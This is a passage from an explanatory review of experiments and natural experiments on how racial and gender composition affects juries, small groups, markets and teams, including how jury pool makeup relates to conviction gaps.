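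Participants first stated privately how severely they would punish the company, either on a scale from 0 to 8 or in dollars. The researchers then randomly assigned them to juries, and each jury had up to 30 minutes to agree unanimously. Afterwards, jurors privately stated their preference using the other measure, and the jury deliberated again to reach a decision on it.

Random assignment produced 154 all-white juries, 208 with one person of colour, 75 with two and only 12 with three or more. "People of colour" here includes participants who were Hispanic (about 6 percent of the total), Black (3 percent) or from other backgrounds (5 percent). When Karpowitz and colleagues counted only Hispanic members, the results were in the same direction but less often statistically significant.

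People of colour initially wanted punishment about 0.8 points harsher on the severity scale. Their presence changed what others privately wanted after the first discussion. Jurors who sat with five white people gave ratings about three-quarters of a point lower than jurors who sat with at least two people of colour, after Karpowitz and colleagues allowed for each juror's original preference. The corresponding difference for jurors who sat with one person of colour was a little under half a point. Averaging cannot explain effects this large, because two members who each want 0.8 points more punishment raise a six-person jury's average starting preference by less than 0.3 points.

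Jury decisions changed much less. The researchers made four comparisons, one for each scale in each round, and composition mattered in only one. In the second round's severity ratings, all-white juries chose punishments about a point lower than juries with two or more people of colour. In *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?*, a summary for The Journal of Politics, the researchers conclude that people of colour can change minds without changing verdicts.

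The detailed results are a little less clear-cut than that. The one significant change in verdicts occurred in the half of the juries where private ratings had changed most, so private views and verdicts changed together there. In the other half, private views about dollar amounts shifted, but the estimate for the later dollar verdicts is too imprecise to show whether they shifted similarly or not at all. The best evidence for the researchers' conclusion comes from the first round in this half, where mixed and all-white juries reached nearly identical severity ratings, but their members then privately wanted different dollar penalties.

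The same data show that identity diversity can be only loosely connected with diversity of opinion. Across juries, the correlation between racial diversity and the spread of opinions was close to zero (0.002 in one half of the experiment and 0.07 in the other). People of colour differed from white people on average, but white people also disagreed a great deal with each other. Juries were more likely to deadlock if their members began with widely scattered preferences, but racial composition made no consistent difference to the chance of deadlock.

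### How the researchers measured the influence deficit

A member with an unusual preference is outnumbered, so the verdict will normally be further from that member's preference than from the other members' preferences. To find an influence deficit, Karpowitz and colleagues therefore had to separate this effect from any effect of race.

They first selected juries with exactly one person of colour, whose starting preference was at least 1.5 points from the average of the other five. For each jury, they calculated how far the verdict was from the dissenter's preference and from the others' preferences. The difference between these distances is the gap in influence. They then calculated the same gap for all-white juries in which one white juror dissented by at least 1.5 points. This "placebo" gap measures how much influence a juror loses just by holding an unusual view.

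In juries studied in The Journal of Politics, the disadvantage of dissenting was roughly 50 percent larger for people of colour than for white jurors. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose five jurors want a punishment of 4 and one wants 7. If juries with a white dissenter settle on 4.5 on average, the dissenter ends up 2.5 points from the verdict and the others 0.5 points, a gap of 2. If juries in which the dissenter is a person of colour settle on 4, the distances are 3 and 0, a gap of 3, which is 50 percent larger.

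Dissenters of colour more often wanted harsher punishment than their juries did, whereas white dissenters were more evenly split. Harsher punishment might be harder to win than lighter punishment, whatever the dissenter's race. To test whether this explained the deficit, Karpowitz and colleagues matched each dissenter of colour with white dissenters who differed from their own juries by the same amount and in the same direction. The deficit remained about as large. It also appeared when they compared pairs of dissenters of colour with matched pairs of white dissenters.

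The jurors' right to veto a verdict did not prevent the deficit, and recordings of the discussions suggest how it arose. Elder, Karpowitz and Mendelberg (2025), in *Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups*, analysed transcripts from 407 of the juries and could link most of the speech to individual members in 147 of them. White members said about 141 more words than people of colour, mentioned specific punishments more often, and spoke closer to both the start and the end of the discussion. They were also more than twice as likely to become foreperson. Differences in preferences did not explain the gap in speaking, and a second person of colour on the jury did not close it.

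When jurors of colour wanted something close to what the jury as a whole wanted, others mentioned their preferences about as often as those of white jurors. When they wanted something far from it, others mentioned their preferences less, but this did not happen to white dissenters. This probably affects the verdict, since about 60 percent of juries chose the punishment they had mentioned most. Elder and colleagues could not randomly assign race, so other differences between white jurors and jurors of colour may explain some of the gaps, though the gaps remained after they allowed for education, gender, age and income.

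Sommers's mixed juries look more equal. Five of the fifteen chose a Black foreperson, the proportion expected by chance, and Black members raised about as many facts as white members. Each of these juries had two Black members and judged a Black defendant. Jurors who leaned towards acquittal, as most Black members did, were usually in the majority. Sommers did not measure whose preferences the other jurors adopted.

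Two later reanalyses checked the calculations in the corporate-damages study. *A Comment on "The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies"* (Kim, Yang and Kim, 2024) reproduced the main results and found no coding errors. *Minds, Not Votes* (2026), by an AI agent publishing as comradeS, also reproduced the main tables but reported a mistake the first team had missed. The software had ignored an instruction to account for the influence that members of a six-person jury have on each other, which made some results look more certain than they were. After the correction, jurors on all-white juries still privately wanted milder punishments than jurors who sat with two or more people of colour. The smaller difference between sitting with one person of colour and sitting with two was no longer statistically significant. The agent's tests also supported the influence deficit among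 dissenters.

### Why the experiments differ on verdicts

The closest thing to a replication of Sommers's experiment with new juries is *Racial diversity and group decision-making in a mock jury experiment* (2022), in which Hakstian, Evett and colleagues showed 30 juries a civil trial about discrimination in a shop. Half of the juries had two Black members and the rest had none. Unlike in Sommers's experiment, the juries with Black members did not deliberate longer or discuss more facts. But they were more likely to side with the customer who had sued, a difference in verdicts that Sommers could not test for, and they awarded more money.

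| Experiment | What the juries decided | Discussion in mixed juries | Verdicts of mixed juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sommers | Guilt of a Black defendant | More facts, fewer errors | Too few convictions to compare |
| Peter-Hagene | Guilt of a Black or white defendant | More facts if the defendant was Black | No different |
| Bergold, first study | Guilt on strong or weak evidence | Higher-level reasoning | No better matched to the evidence |
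| Hakstian and colleagues | Discrimination by a shop | No longer, no more facts | More often for the customer, with higher awards |
| Karpowitz and colleagues | Punishment of a company | Private opinions became harsher | No consistent change |

The findings probably differ partly because the cases did. In the discrimination trial, race was the subject of the dispute. Some jurors accused the customer of playing the "race card", while others stressed the harm that racism does. Jurors' experiences of being treated with suspicion in shops would have been directly relevant and could have produced a large difference in first votes. The corporate cases had no such connection with race. People of colour were harsher on average, but often only one of them was on the jury, and a modest difference in starting views can have little effect when jurors compromise on a unanimous number.

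Sommers's jurors could see each other before they first voted, so the jury's racial composition could affect even that vote. In the corporate study, jurors recorded their first preferences before they knew who would be on their jury. Composition could influence them only later, through discussion and private reconsideration, and the study was not designed to detect the effect that was largest in Sommers's first votes.

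The experiments also differ in how small an effect on verdicts they could detect. With 15 juries of each kind, if five of one kind convicted, at least twelve of the other would have to convict for the difference to be statistically significant under Fisher's exact test. Hakstian and colleagues found a difference with that many juries, which suggests it was large. A smaller experiment that finds no effect on verdicts could easily have missed a moderate one. Even the corporate study, with 449 juries, gives much less precise results for jury decisions than for the private opinions of 2,694 people.

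The results are more consistent for discussion, except in the discrimination trial. In three of the experiments in the table, mixed juries covered more facts or reasoned at a higher level in at least some conditions. None of the five experiments shows that mixed juries reduce an outcome gap between Black and white defendants. Only Peter-Hagene varied the defendant's race, and outcomes favoured the Black defendant in both kinds of jury. Mock jurors also know that nobody will go to prison, which may make it easier to give a defendant the benefit of the doubt.

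## Laboratory experiments on why composition matters

White people on Sommers's mixed juries were less likely to vote guilty even before anyone had discussed the case. They had not yet heard anything new from the Black jurors, so being in a mixed group must itself have affected their votes. In a later review chapter, Sommers argued that many benefits of racially diverse groups come from such changes in white members, and not only from information that other members bring.

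Psychologists have proposed several reasons for these changes. People may prepare more carefully when they expect to meet someone unlike themselves, go along with the group less, check other people's choices more closely, or try not to look prejudiced. Researchers have tested each idea separately, usually with tasks much simpler than a trial.

### Preparing for a meeting

In *Social Category Diversity Promotes Premeeting Elaboration*, Loyd, Wang and colleagues (2013) gave 26 female students the file on a fictional murder in which the evidence pointed equally to three suspects. After each student chose a suspect, the researchers told her that her partner had chosen a different one and supported either her own political party or the rival party. The partner did not exist. Each student then wrote a statement for the partner to read before they met. Coders who did not know which partner she expected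 used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate how thoroughly she had considered the evidence.

Students expecting a political opponent averaged 5.1 and those expecting an ally averaged 3.3, a difference of 1.22 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Loyd and colleagues think people want to get along with others like themselves, and that thinking hard about a disagreement puts that at risk. Consistent with this, students expecting an opponent cared less about getting along, relative to finding the right answer, than students expecting an ally did.

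To test this explanation, the researchers ran a second experiment with 160 students. They told some to concentrate on getting along with their partner and others to concentrate on the task.

| Instruction | Average rating, partner from own party | Average rating, partner from rival party |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.80 | 4.76 |
| Concentrate on getting along | 4.24 | 4.09 |
| Concentrate on the task | 4.39 | 4.78 |

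Without instructions, students again prepared better for a partner from the rival party, but the difference was smaller, at 0.83 standard deviations. Telling students to get along removed this advantage, as the explanation predicts. The results for partners from the same party fit the explanation less well. Those students were supposedly trying to get along already, yet they prepared somewhat better when told to do so than when given no instructions. They also prepared somewhat better with the other instruction. Neither increase was statistically significant, so both may be due to chance.

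The third experiment used 32 real pairs of women. Each woman drew a strip of paper that assigned her to a red or a blue group, and wore a T-shirt in that colour. Because the colours were random, neither group had information that the other lacked. This time the murder had a correct solution, and the partners met to agree on an answer. Pairs with different shirts prepared better, by 0.80 standard deviations, and 77 percent of them named the right culprit, compared with 40 percent of pairs with matching shirts.

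Those percentages and the paper's odds ratio correspond to 13 of 17 pairs and 6 of 15. The difference is just statistically significant by the paper's test but just misses the usual threshold by Fisher's exact test (p ≈ 0.07). The size of the effect in the first experiment is also doubtful. With about 13 people in each condition, only a difference of roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more would be significant, so significant results from samples this small tend to exaggerate the true effect.

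Loyd and colleagues were interested only in disagreement, so the partners in all three experiments disagreed from the start. The experiments therefore didn't test whether people prepare better for a meeting with someone who is unlike them but shares their opinion.

### Going along with the group

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room worked for Asch and often gave the same wrong answer. Many participants went along with it. *Mere Membership in Racially Diverse Groups Reduces Conformity* (Gaither, Apfelbaum and colleagues, 2018) adapted this method to college admissions. A white participant joined three people who worked for the researchers and repeatedly endorsed clearly inferior applicants.

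In an article for the business magazine Entrepreneur, Apfelbaum and Gaither report that participants yielded to the majority about 30 percent of the time in all-white groups, much as in classic conformity research, and about 20 percent in racially diverse groups. The members did not discuss the applicants, so nobody could have offered a better argument. A second study found the same pattern online, where participants could not read each other's faces. The researchers say the difference arose because white people in all-white groups were more likely to reconsider their original choice after seeing what the others had chosen.

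A fall of ten percentage points could matter a great deal in a large group. In the "opinion leader" model, if voters are right 70 percent of the time on their own and the leader is mistaken, the majority in a very large group is almost certainly wrong when voters copy the leader 30 percent of the time, but almost certainly right when they do so 20 percent of the time. The comparison is loose because Gaither's participants faced a visible majority, not a leader.

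A less flattering explanation of the result is that white participants may have given less weight to the opinions of people of other races. *Racial Attention Deficit* describes evidence that white Americans pay less attention to Black peers and so miss chances to learn from them, although this deficit closed when they could see those peers' continuing successes. Ignoring the majority helped participants in Gaither's experiment because the majority was wrong, but it would have made them less accurate if the majority had been right. A third study partly addresses this explanation by including diverse groups with a second white member. Participants still conformed less than in all-white groups, but they may still have discounted the other members.

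Other research suggests that people generally conform more to their own group, though the size of the effect varies. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 experiment with 76 political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina, who conformed more to a majority from their own group. In *Peer influence*, a study with 24 participants, people's judgments matched those of a member of their own group in 67.8 percent of trials and those of an outsider in 65.4 percent. An older meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Bond and Smith also found less conformity to outsiders. But according to *An fMRI study on the neural correlates of social conformity*, the difference was not statistically significant after Bond and Smith controlled for culture, gender and the date of the study.

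### Checking other people's choices

*Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles* (Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues, 2014) tested whether a market's ethnic composition affects how much traders trust each other's decisions. In the experiment, 180 people in Southeast Asia and North America traded stocks for cash earnings in 30 markets of six. Everyone in the uniform markets came from the dominant local ethnic group, while each diverse market included at least one trader from a minority. Traders saw each other in a waiting room, then traded by computer from separate cubicles without knowing who had made which offer.

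Every trader had enough information to calculate what the stocks were worth, so a price well above that value was a collective mistake, or bubble. By the researchers' measure, prices matched true values 58 percent better in diverse markets. Traders in uniform markets were more likely to accept inflated offers. Levine and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these traders trusted the judgment of people like themselves too much.

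Participants had also taken a pricing test alone before trading, and those in the two kinds of market scored about equally. When they traded, participants in diverse markets priced more accurately than they had on the test, while those in uniform markets priced less accurately. It is hard to attribute this difference to information that minority traders had, since everybody had the same information.

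Levine and colleagues also say that traders in uniform markets made more similar mistakes. If so, ethnic diversity would reduce correlated errors as well as individual ones. But the evidence for this is weaker than for prices. The researchers call the difference significant, although its p-value of 0.068 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

In *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles*, the finance professor Jayanth Varma (2014) finds the theory behind the experiment persuasive but is unimpressed by the experiment itself. He points out that no market consisted entirely of minority traders, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of mixing people from the effect of having minority traders present. Participants had training in business or finance, and minority members who choose such training may be unusually talented. The pricing test partly addresses this concern, because it showed no advantage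 for the diverse markets. However, its ten hypothetical questions may not measure everything that makes someone good at live trading.

Results from experimental markets have also replicated poorly. *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?* (Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2024) tested findings from four prominent studies with new data from 166 markets and 1,544 participants. Only three of 14 statistically significant results replicated, and the average effect was 2.9 percent of the original. The four studies did not include Levine's experiment, but they did include *Thar SHE Blows?* (Eckel and Füllbrunn, 2015), which had reported smaller bubbles in markets with a larger share of women. The new data did not confirm that finding.

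Mixing traders can even make prices less accurate. *Diversity in Cognitive Ability Enlarges Mispricing in Experimental Asset Markets* compared markets of six high scorers on a cognitive ability test, six low scorers, or three of each. Prices strayed furthest from true values in the mixed markets. This result counts against the idea that any visible or known difference between traders makes them more careful, although differences in ability are not the same as cognitive diversity.

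### Trying not to look prejudiced

In *Cognitive Effects of Racial Diversity*, Mahoney, Sommers and Warp studied the period before a discussion, as Loyd did, but looked at racial differences between members. White participants read background material on a race-related topic. Those who expected to discuss it with a racially diverse group understood it better than those who expected an all-white group, and a second experiment replicated this. The result fits the idea that white people work harder when they worry about saying something ignorant or prejudiced. It also fits the simpler explanation that expecting to meet people of other races makes a text about race more interesting.

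Expecting to justify an opinion can affect how people think even when prejudice is not an issue. In experiments that began in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock told people that they would have to explain their opinions to a listener. Those who did not know the listener's views tended to think in more complex and self-critical ways, while those who did tended to shift their stated opinions towards the listener's.

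This distinction matters for mixed juries. A white juror who does not know what the Black jurors think may examine the evidence more carefully, while one who assumes that they favour acquittal may simply lean that way too. Either reaction would produce fewer guilty votes before discussion, as in Sommers's experiment, but only careful examination would improve the juror's judgment. The lower rate of factual errors on mixed juries suggests that accommodating other jurors' presumed views does not fully explain the result.

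Concern about looking prejudiced also fits poorly with Loyd's explanation. Loyd's students prepared better for an opponent because they cared less about getting along, whereas a juror who fears seeming racist presumably cares more about what the others think. Both explanations can be true, since few people worry about seeming prejudiced against a rival party or a different T-shirt. But if race makes people anxious to be liked, Loyd's second experiment suggests that they could lose some of the benefit to their preparation.

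### From accuracy to fairness

These experiments measured how thoroughly participants wrote or read, whether they named the right culprit, whether they endorsed a weak applicant and how well they priced a stock. None measured whether people from two social groups were treated differently. To conclude that the same mechanisms make decisions fairer, we need a further assumption about where unfairness comes from.

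If jurors fall back on stereotypes when they have not studied the evidence, better preparation should reduce both the outcome gap and the error-rate gap. But if the evidence is lopsided, for example because the police search one group far more often, careful jurors may still reproduce the imbalance. Reduced conformity can help the one juror who sees that a case is weak, but it can also help a prejudiced juror hold out against eleven people with better arguments.

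Levine and colleagues argue that ethnic diversity creates "friction", which is useful in a market, where trusting other people's prices is dangerous, but can cause conflict in groups that need to cooperate. Jurors need some scepticism and some cooperation, because they have to question each other and still agree on a verdict.

### Women, men and the decision rule

A series of experiments on gender measured fairness more directly, by recording who was heard and how groups chose to divide money. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) assembled 94 groups of five at two US sites, one in a liberal area and one in a conservative area. They randomly varied the number of women in each group from zero to five and told each group to decide either by majority or unanimously.

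Each group had to choose a principle for distributing income, including how far to guarantee a minimum for the poorest. Members knew the principle would determine their own earnings in the experiment, and the researchers asked them to imagine it would also apply to society. The researchers recorded each person's speech separately and measured how influential members thought they and others had been.

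In most mixed groups, women spoke for less than three-quarters as long as men. Whether they did depended on the combination of the number of women and the decision rule.

| Decision rule | Women outnumbered | Women in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Women speak less and have less authority | The gap disappears |
| Unanimity | The gap disappears | Some gap remains |

This may be because of how many votes each rule requires. Under majority rule in a group of five, any three members, whether men or women, can decide without the other two. Under unanimity, the men need the agreement of even a lone woman, so they have a reason to listen to her. But unanimity also protects outnumbered men, which may explain why it did not help women who were already in the majority.

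*Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, by Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, found the effect in how people interrupted speakers. In groups that had few women and decided by majority, women received more hostile interruptions than supportive ones, and then both they and others saw them as less influential. When women were numerous, or when the group had to be unanimous, women received more supportive interruptions than hostile ones.

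Groups in which women had more authority also made decisions that were more generous to the poor. In a 2014 paper on the same experiment, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Nicholas Goedert reported that under majority rule, women talked more about children, the poor and the needy when there were more women in the group. Men's topics shifted in the same direction, and the groups' decisions became more generous. The number of women mattered less when groups had to decide unanimously.

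More equal discussion makes a procedure fairer on almost any view. Whether a higher guaranteed minimum is fairer depends on what people think the better-off owe to the poor, and an experiment cannot settle that. The sample is also small for such a detailed pattern, since dividing 94 groups among six compositions and two rules leaves only about eight for each combination.

These findings seem to suggest that requiring a unanimous verdict should protect jurors who are few in number. Yet in the corporate-damages experiment, jurors of colour had less influence than other jurors even though their juries had to be unanimous. A veto may help less when a group disregards members because of their race, or the gap might have been even larger under majority rule, which that experiment did not include.

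Race and gender can also interact. Toosi, Sommers and Ambady, in *Getting a Word in Group-wise*, found that white men spoke more than white women in all-white groups and that raters found the men more persuasive. In racially diverse groups, white men and white women spoke for the same amount of time and were rated equally persuasive. Adding members of one social group may therefore change how existing members of another are treated, which researchers will miss if they look only at the newcomers.

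### Diversity in larger samples of teams

If the mechanisms in these experiments usually improved decisions, diverse teams should tend to outperform uniform ones. In *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports to see whether they do. A journal reviewed and accepted their plan before anyone knew the results (a format called a registered report), which makes it harder for researchers to choose a method that gives the answer they want.

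On average, teams with more demographic, job-related or cognitive diversity performed better, but all three correlations were below 0.1. At a correlation of 0.1, diversity accounts for 1 percent of the variation in performance. The more diverse of two randomly chosen teams would perform better about 53 percent of the time, assuming that both measures follow a bell curve. If half the teams were mixed and half uniform, their average performance would differ by about 0.2 standard deviations. By comparison, Loyd's experiments found differences in preparation of 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations when students received no special instructions.

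Wallrich and colleagues looked for conditions that could explain why results varied between studies. Diversity had a more positive relationship with performance when tasks were complex or called for creativity, and in cultures that were more individualistic and less deferential to authority. But few conditions produced a substantial correlation. Persuasion's *Diversity Won't Make Your Company More (Or Less) Productive* notes that the analysis contradicts the popular claims that diversity always helps teams and that it inherently harms them.

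In a separate meta-analysis of what happens inside teams, *It's about the process, not the product*, Traylor, Dinh and colleagues (2024) combined 406 results from 38,304 teams. They expected demographic diversity to lead members to exchange and think through more information, but also to divide each other into "us" and "them". They found support only for the division. This directly challenges the laboratory work, since most of the experiments above report more thorough thinking.

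The findings from both kinds of research may be correct for the groups studied. Experimenters choose tasks on which extra care improves the result, and they make sure that members notice their differences. In Loyd's experiments they also made sure that partners disagreed. Colleagues in an ordinary team may agree about most things or do routine work that needs little thought. Wallrich and colleagues found that how long a team had existed made little difference, which suggests that the contrast between strangers in a laboratory and people who have worked together for years does not explain much of the disagreement.

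Most workplaces do not assign people to teams at random, either. If firms put their most varied teams on their hardest problems, diversity could look less useful than it is. It could look more useful if successful firms can afford to recruit more widely. The small average is therefore not a reliable estimate of the effect of changing a team's membership. Wallrich and colleagues associate complexity with better results from diversity, and the evidence in jury trials is often complex. But jurors are strangers who meet for a single case, and performance at work is a poor measure of whether juries treat defendants alike.

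## Natural experiments in criminal trials

Court records are a better place to look for unequal treatment, because they describe real defendants who faced prison sentences. But comparing the verdicts of juries that had Black members with those of all-white juries can mislead, because lawyers choose jurors with the case in mind, as the opening section noted. Juries with Black members may tend to hear weaker cases, which would make them look more lenient than they are. If prosecutors with weak evidence are especially keen to remove Black people, all-white juries will hear many of the weakest cases and look too lenient instead.

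Researchers can get around this problem because, by chance, the jury pool includes Black people on some days and not on others. They can sort trials by who was in the pool, regardless of who ended up on the jury, and compare verdicts. Medical researchers do much the same when they compare everyone they offered a drug, including patients who never took it, with everyone they didn't. Economists call studies like the jury comparison natural experiments, because chance or an outside event, rather than a researcher, assigns the groups.

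### Two counties in Florida

In *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (2010), Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson used this method on felony trials in Sarasota and Lake counties between 2000 and 2010. The final version, from 2012, covers 712 trials.

| Jury pool | Black defendants convicted | White defendants convicted | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Black person | 81% | 66% | 15 points |
| At least one Black person | 71% | 73% | −2 points |

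When the pool had at least one Black member, juries convicted Black defendants less often and white defendants more often, and both changes helped close the gap. If half the defendants had been Black, the overall conviction rate would have been 73.5 percent with no Black person in the pool and 72 percent with at least one. Total convictions alone would therefore have shown little effect from the pool's makeup.

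The gap fell by an estimated 17 points, with a standard error of 7, so the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 points. The separate changes for Black and white defendants are even less certain. If about half the defendants were Black, sampling error alone gives each change a standard error of roughly 5 points, so the ten-point fall for Black defendants is just statistically significant and the seven-point rise for white defendants is not.

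These results depend on the pools being random, and the share of pools with no Black member is close to what random selection would produce. Black people made up 3.9 percent of pool members, and a typical pool had 27 people. If the court drew each person independently, the chance that none of the 27 was Black is 0.961²⁷, or about 34 percent. The actual share was 36 percent, and with 712 trials, luck could easily produce a difference of two points. If officials had steered Black people towards particular trials, those pools would have had several Black members each and more of the others would have had none. Anwar and colleagues also looked for a link between the pool's racial make-up and the defendant's race or the charges, and found no sign of one.

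### How someone who never serves can change a verdict

At least one Black juror served in only about 40 percent of the trials whose pool had a Black member. For those jurors to account for the whole 17-point change, the gap would have to shrink by more than 40 points in the trials where they served (17 ÷ 0.4). One juror can block a unanimous verdict, but an average effect that large would be remarkable.

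The researchers' explanation is that a Black person in the pool can use up one of the prosecutor's challenges. *Down to the Last Strike* (Kostyshak and Sukhatme, 2025) sets out the argument in words. In an invented example, a jury of six is chosen from a pool of ten, and each side has two challenges. Each person's score is the number of times in ten that they would vote to convict a particular Black defendant. The defence removes the two people it expects to be harshest, and the prosecutor removes the two who seem most lenient.

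| | No Black person in the pool | One Black person in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in the pool | 9, 8, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 9, 8, 7, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and a Black person whom the prosecutor expects to score 1 |
| Defence removes | 9, 8 | 9, 8 |
| Prosecutor removes | 3, 2 | 2, the Black person |
| Jury | 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 4 | 7, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Average score | 5.8 | 5.3 |

In the second pool, a Black person has replaced someone who scored 6. The prosecutor uses a challenge on that person and has only one left for the two most lenient white people, so one of them stays. Neither jury has a Black member, but the second is less inclined to convict. The prosecutor's expectation of how the Black person would vote is enough to produce this effect, regardless of how that person would really have voted.

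Lawyers' challenges to jurors probably changed the verdict in at least one of 12 criminal trials in Illinois, according to a 1977 study by Hans Zeisel and Shari Diamond that Kostyshak and Sukhatme describe. Zeisel and Diamond assembled extra juries for these trials from people whom the lawyers had removed or who had not been needed, and gave them a shortened version of the facts.

The mechanism is another reason to distrust comparisons of seated juries. In the Florida data, about 74 percent of trials had no Black juror, but slightly more than half of those had a Black person in the pool. Comparing seated juries would count these trials as unaffected by Black participation, although the lawyers' choices may already have changed the jury. Anwar and colleagues found that verdicts were much more weakly related to the race of seated jurors than to the race of pool members.

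The higher conviction rate for white defendants is harder to explain this way. Defence lawyers would have to use their challenges to remove Black people, leaving white people who were inclined to convict. That is possible, though later evidence from North Carolina suggests that defence lawyers tend to remove white people. Alternatively, white members of the pool may have thought differently about the case after sitting through the lawyers' questions with Black members, as white jurors in Sommers's experiment did before discussion. We cannot tell these explanations apart using verdicts alone.

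### What equal conviction rates leave open

Because chance assigned the pools, the evidence against Black defendants should have been about equally strong whether or not the pool had a Black member, and so should the evidence against white defendants. The study can therefore attribute the change in the gap to the pool. It cannot show what the gap should have been, because the researchers had no measure of how strong the evidence was in each case.

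The study therefore measured a gap in outcomes, not in error rates. If police and prosecutors in these counties brought Black defendants to trial on weaker evidence, for example, the nearly equal rates in the second row of the table were still unfair.

The study did find a kind of unfairness that can be identified without knowing who was guilty. Taken at face value, the figures mean that at least ten in every hundred Black defendants would have received a different verdict if the court had drawn a different kind of jury pool. Opposite verdicts on the same evidence cannot both be right, and the defendants had no say in which kind of pool they got.

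Both counties were also mostly white. With pools of 27 people and a Black share of 3.9 percent, fewer than one pool in ten would have had three or more Black members. The study therefore provides evidence about the effect of going from no Black pool members to one or two, but little evidence about Atlanta or Detroit, where a pool without Black members would be very rare.

### Race and neighbourhood in other American courts

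*Race, Gender, and Juries* (Flanagan, 2018) found partly similar results in North Carolina. Jury pools with higher proportions of white men led to more convictions of Black men relative to white men, which is consistent with the Florida results. But pools with more Black men led to more acquittals for all defendants, whereas in Florida the conviction rate for white defendants was, if anything, higher when the pool had a Black member. This difference matters for fairness because more leniency towards everyone could leave the gap in outcomes between Black and white defendants unchanged.

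Flanagan's data are also relevant to the Florida mechanism. According to Kostyshak and Sukhatme's summary, prosecutors tended to remove Black potential jurors, defence lawyers tended to remove white ones, and the prosecutors' challenges raised the conviction rate when the defendant was a Black man. In a KANW radio interview about the trial over the killing of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man, Flanagan said lawyers might reverse their usual assumptions because, although Black jurors are usually more likely to acquit, both sides probably expected them to see this killing as murder.

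The Florida team later studied Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, in *Unequal Jury Representation and Its Consequences* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2021). They had records of about 300,000 people who answered a jury summons, but the records did not include race, so they used each person's zip code instead. A quarter of zip codes supplied less than 61 percent of the pool members expected from their adult population, and another quarter supplied more than 139 percent. Zip codes with too few pool members were on average 26 percent Black, compared with 10 percent for those with too many.

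Most of this imbalance already existed when people arrived in the courtroom, and the lawyers' challenges added fairly little. According to a 2013 newspaper report cited in the study, fewer than a third of the people summoned in Harris County appeared. The post office returned a fifth of the summonses as undeliverable, and more than a third of the people summoned never responded. Policing challenges more strictly under *Batson* cannot seat jurors who were never in the pool.

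To measure the consequences, Anwar and colleagues studied 734 trials in which the defendant faced a possible life sentence and the jury would set the punishment. The court randomly assigned about 65 people to each trial, so some defendants' jury pools had more people from the over-represented areas than others. The researchers ran 168 comparisons between features of the pools and features of the cases. Five were significant at the 5 percent level, fewer than the roughly eight expected by chance.

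Black defendants who drew more people from the over-represented areas received longer sentences and were more likely to get life. The researchers found no significant such effect for white or Hispanic defendants. They estimated that if every neighbourhood supplied its proper share of the pool, the median sentence for Black defendants, counting an acquittal as zero, would fall from 31.5 years to 16, and the proportion receiving life would fall by more than half. White defendants would receive somewhat longer sentences, but this estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

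These numbers probably overstate the effect of a reform. The researchers call them an upper bound because they used population counts from 2000, which made fast-growing areas look more over-represented than they were. They also had to assume that people who ignore a summons would behave on a jury like neighbours who answer one.

The simulated pool is also very different from the pools that defendants actually drew. The share of pool members from the least represented areas would rise from 25 to 46 percent, and the share from the most represented areas would fall from 25 to 12 percent. If chance alone determines a pool of 65, a share that averages 25 percent will usually stay within about 11 points of that figure. Few of the 734 trials can have had a pool like the simulated one, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

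The data also do not show whether the jurors' own race was responsible, because white people who live in mixed neighbourhoods may judge Black defendants differently than white people in the suburbs do. The effects of neighbourhood racial make-up were no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for income, education and other local characteristics. Courts could still act on the finding by sending more summonses to under-represented areas, as a handful of jurisdictions already do. The benefits might reach defendants who never go to trial, since lawyers negotiate plea bargains with the likely verdict in mind.

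### Women on London juries

A law passed in 1919 opened English juries to women, and the first women jurors served in London in January 1921. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2017), in *A Jury of Her Peers*, transcribed handwritten court books from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, for 1918 to 1926 and identified jurors' gender from their names. More than 60 percent of juries had at least one woman in 1921, and about 90 percent did by 1923, usually with two or three women among the twelve jurors.

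The overall conviction rate did not change significantly after women joined juries. This fits what a government lawyer at the court said in April 1921, that mixed juries returned the same verdicts as men alone. But the conviction rate rose by 16 percentage points for sex offences, and fell by 10 points for property crimes and 13 for violent crimes. Before the reform, juries were about equally likely to convict in violent cases with male and female victims. Afterwards, they were 20 points more likely to convict when the victim was female.

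The reform made verdicts less equal by the outcome-gap standard. But the earlier equality may have meant only that men took violence against women too lightly, in which case the new gap was an improvement. We can't tell from the court books whether this is so, because nobody knows which defendants were guilty.

Comparing years is also riskier than comparing randomly drawn pools, because other things can change between years. The mix of crimes shifted slightly after the reform, so the researchers adjusted for the charges and other features of each case. They found no accompanying change in guilty pleas or sentence lengths, which makes a general change in the courts less likely.

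The result for violent crimes has further support. The Old Bailey often kept the same jury for several trials in a row, and in the trials after the first, the number of women on the jury was unrelated to the victim's gender. In these trials too, juries with more women convicted more often for violence against women relative to violence against men.

The rise for sex offences is harder to attribute to women on the jury, because only 56 percent of rape trials and 27 percent of trials for other sex offences had a woman juror after the reform. In one case about relations between two men, the judge invited the three women on the jury to leave if they preferred, and one did. The men who remained may have taken such cases more seriously after a judge or lawyer had drawn attention to them, or press coverage of the reform may have influenced men. Attitudes may also have been changing anyway.

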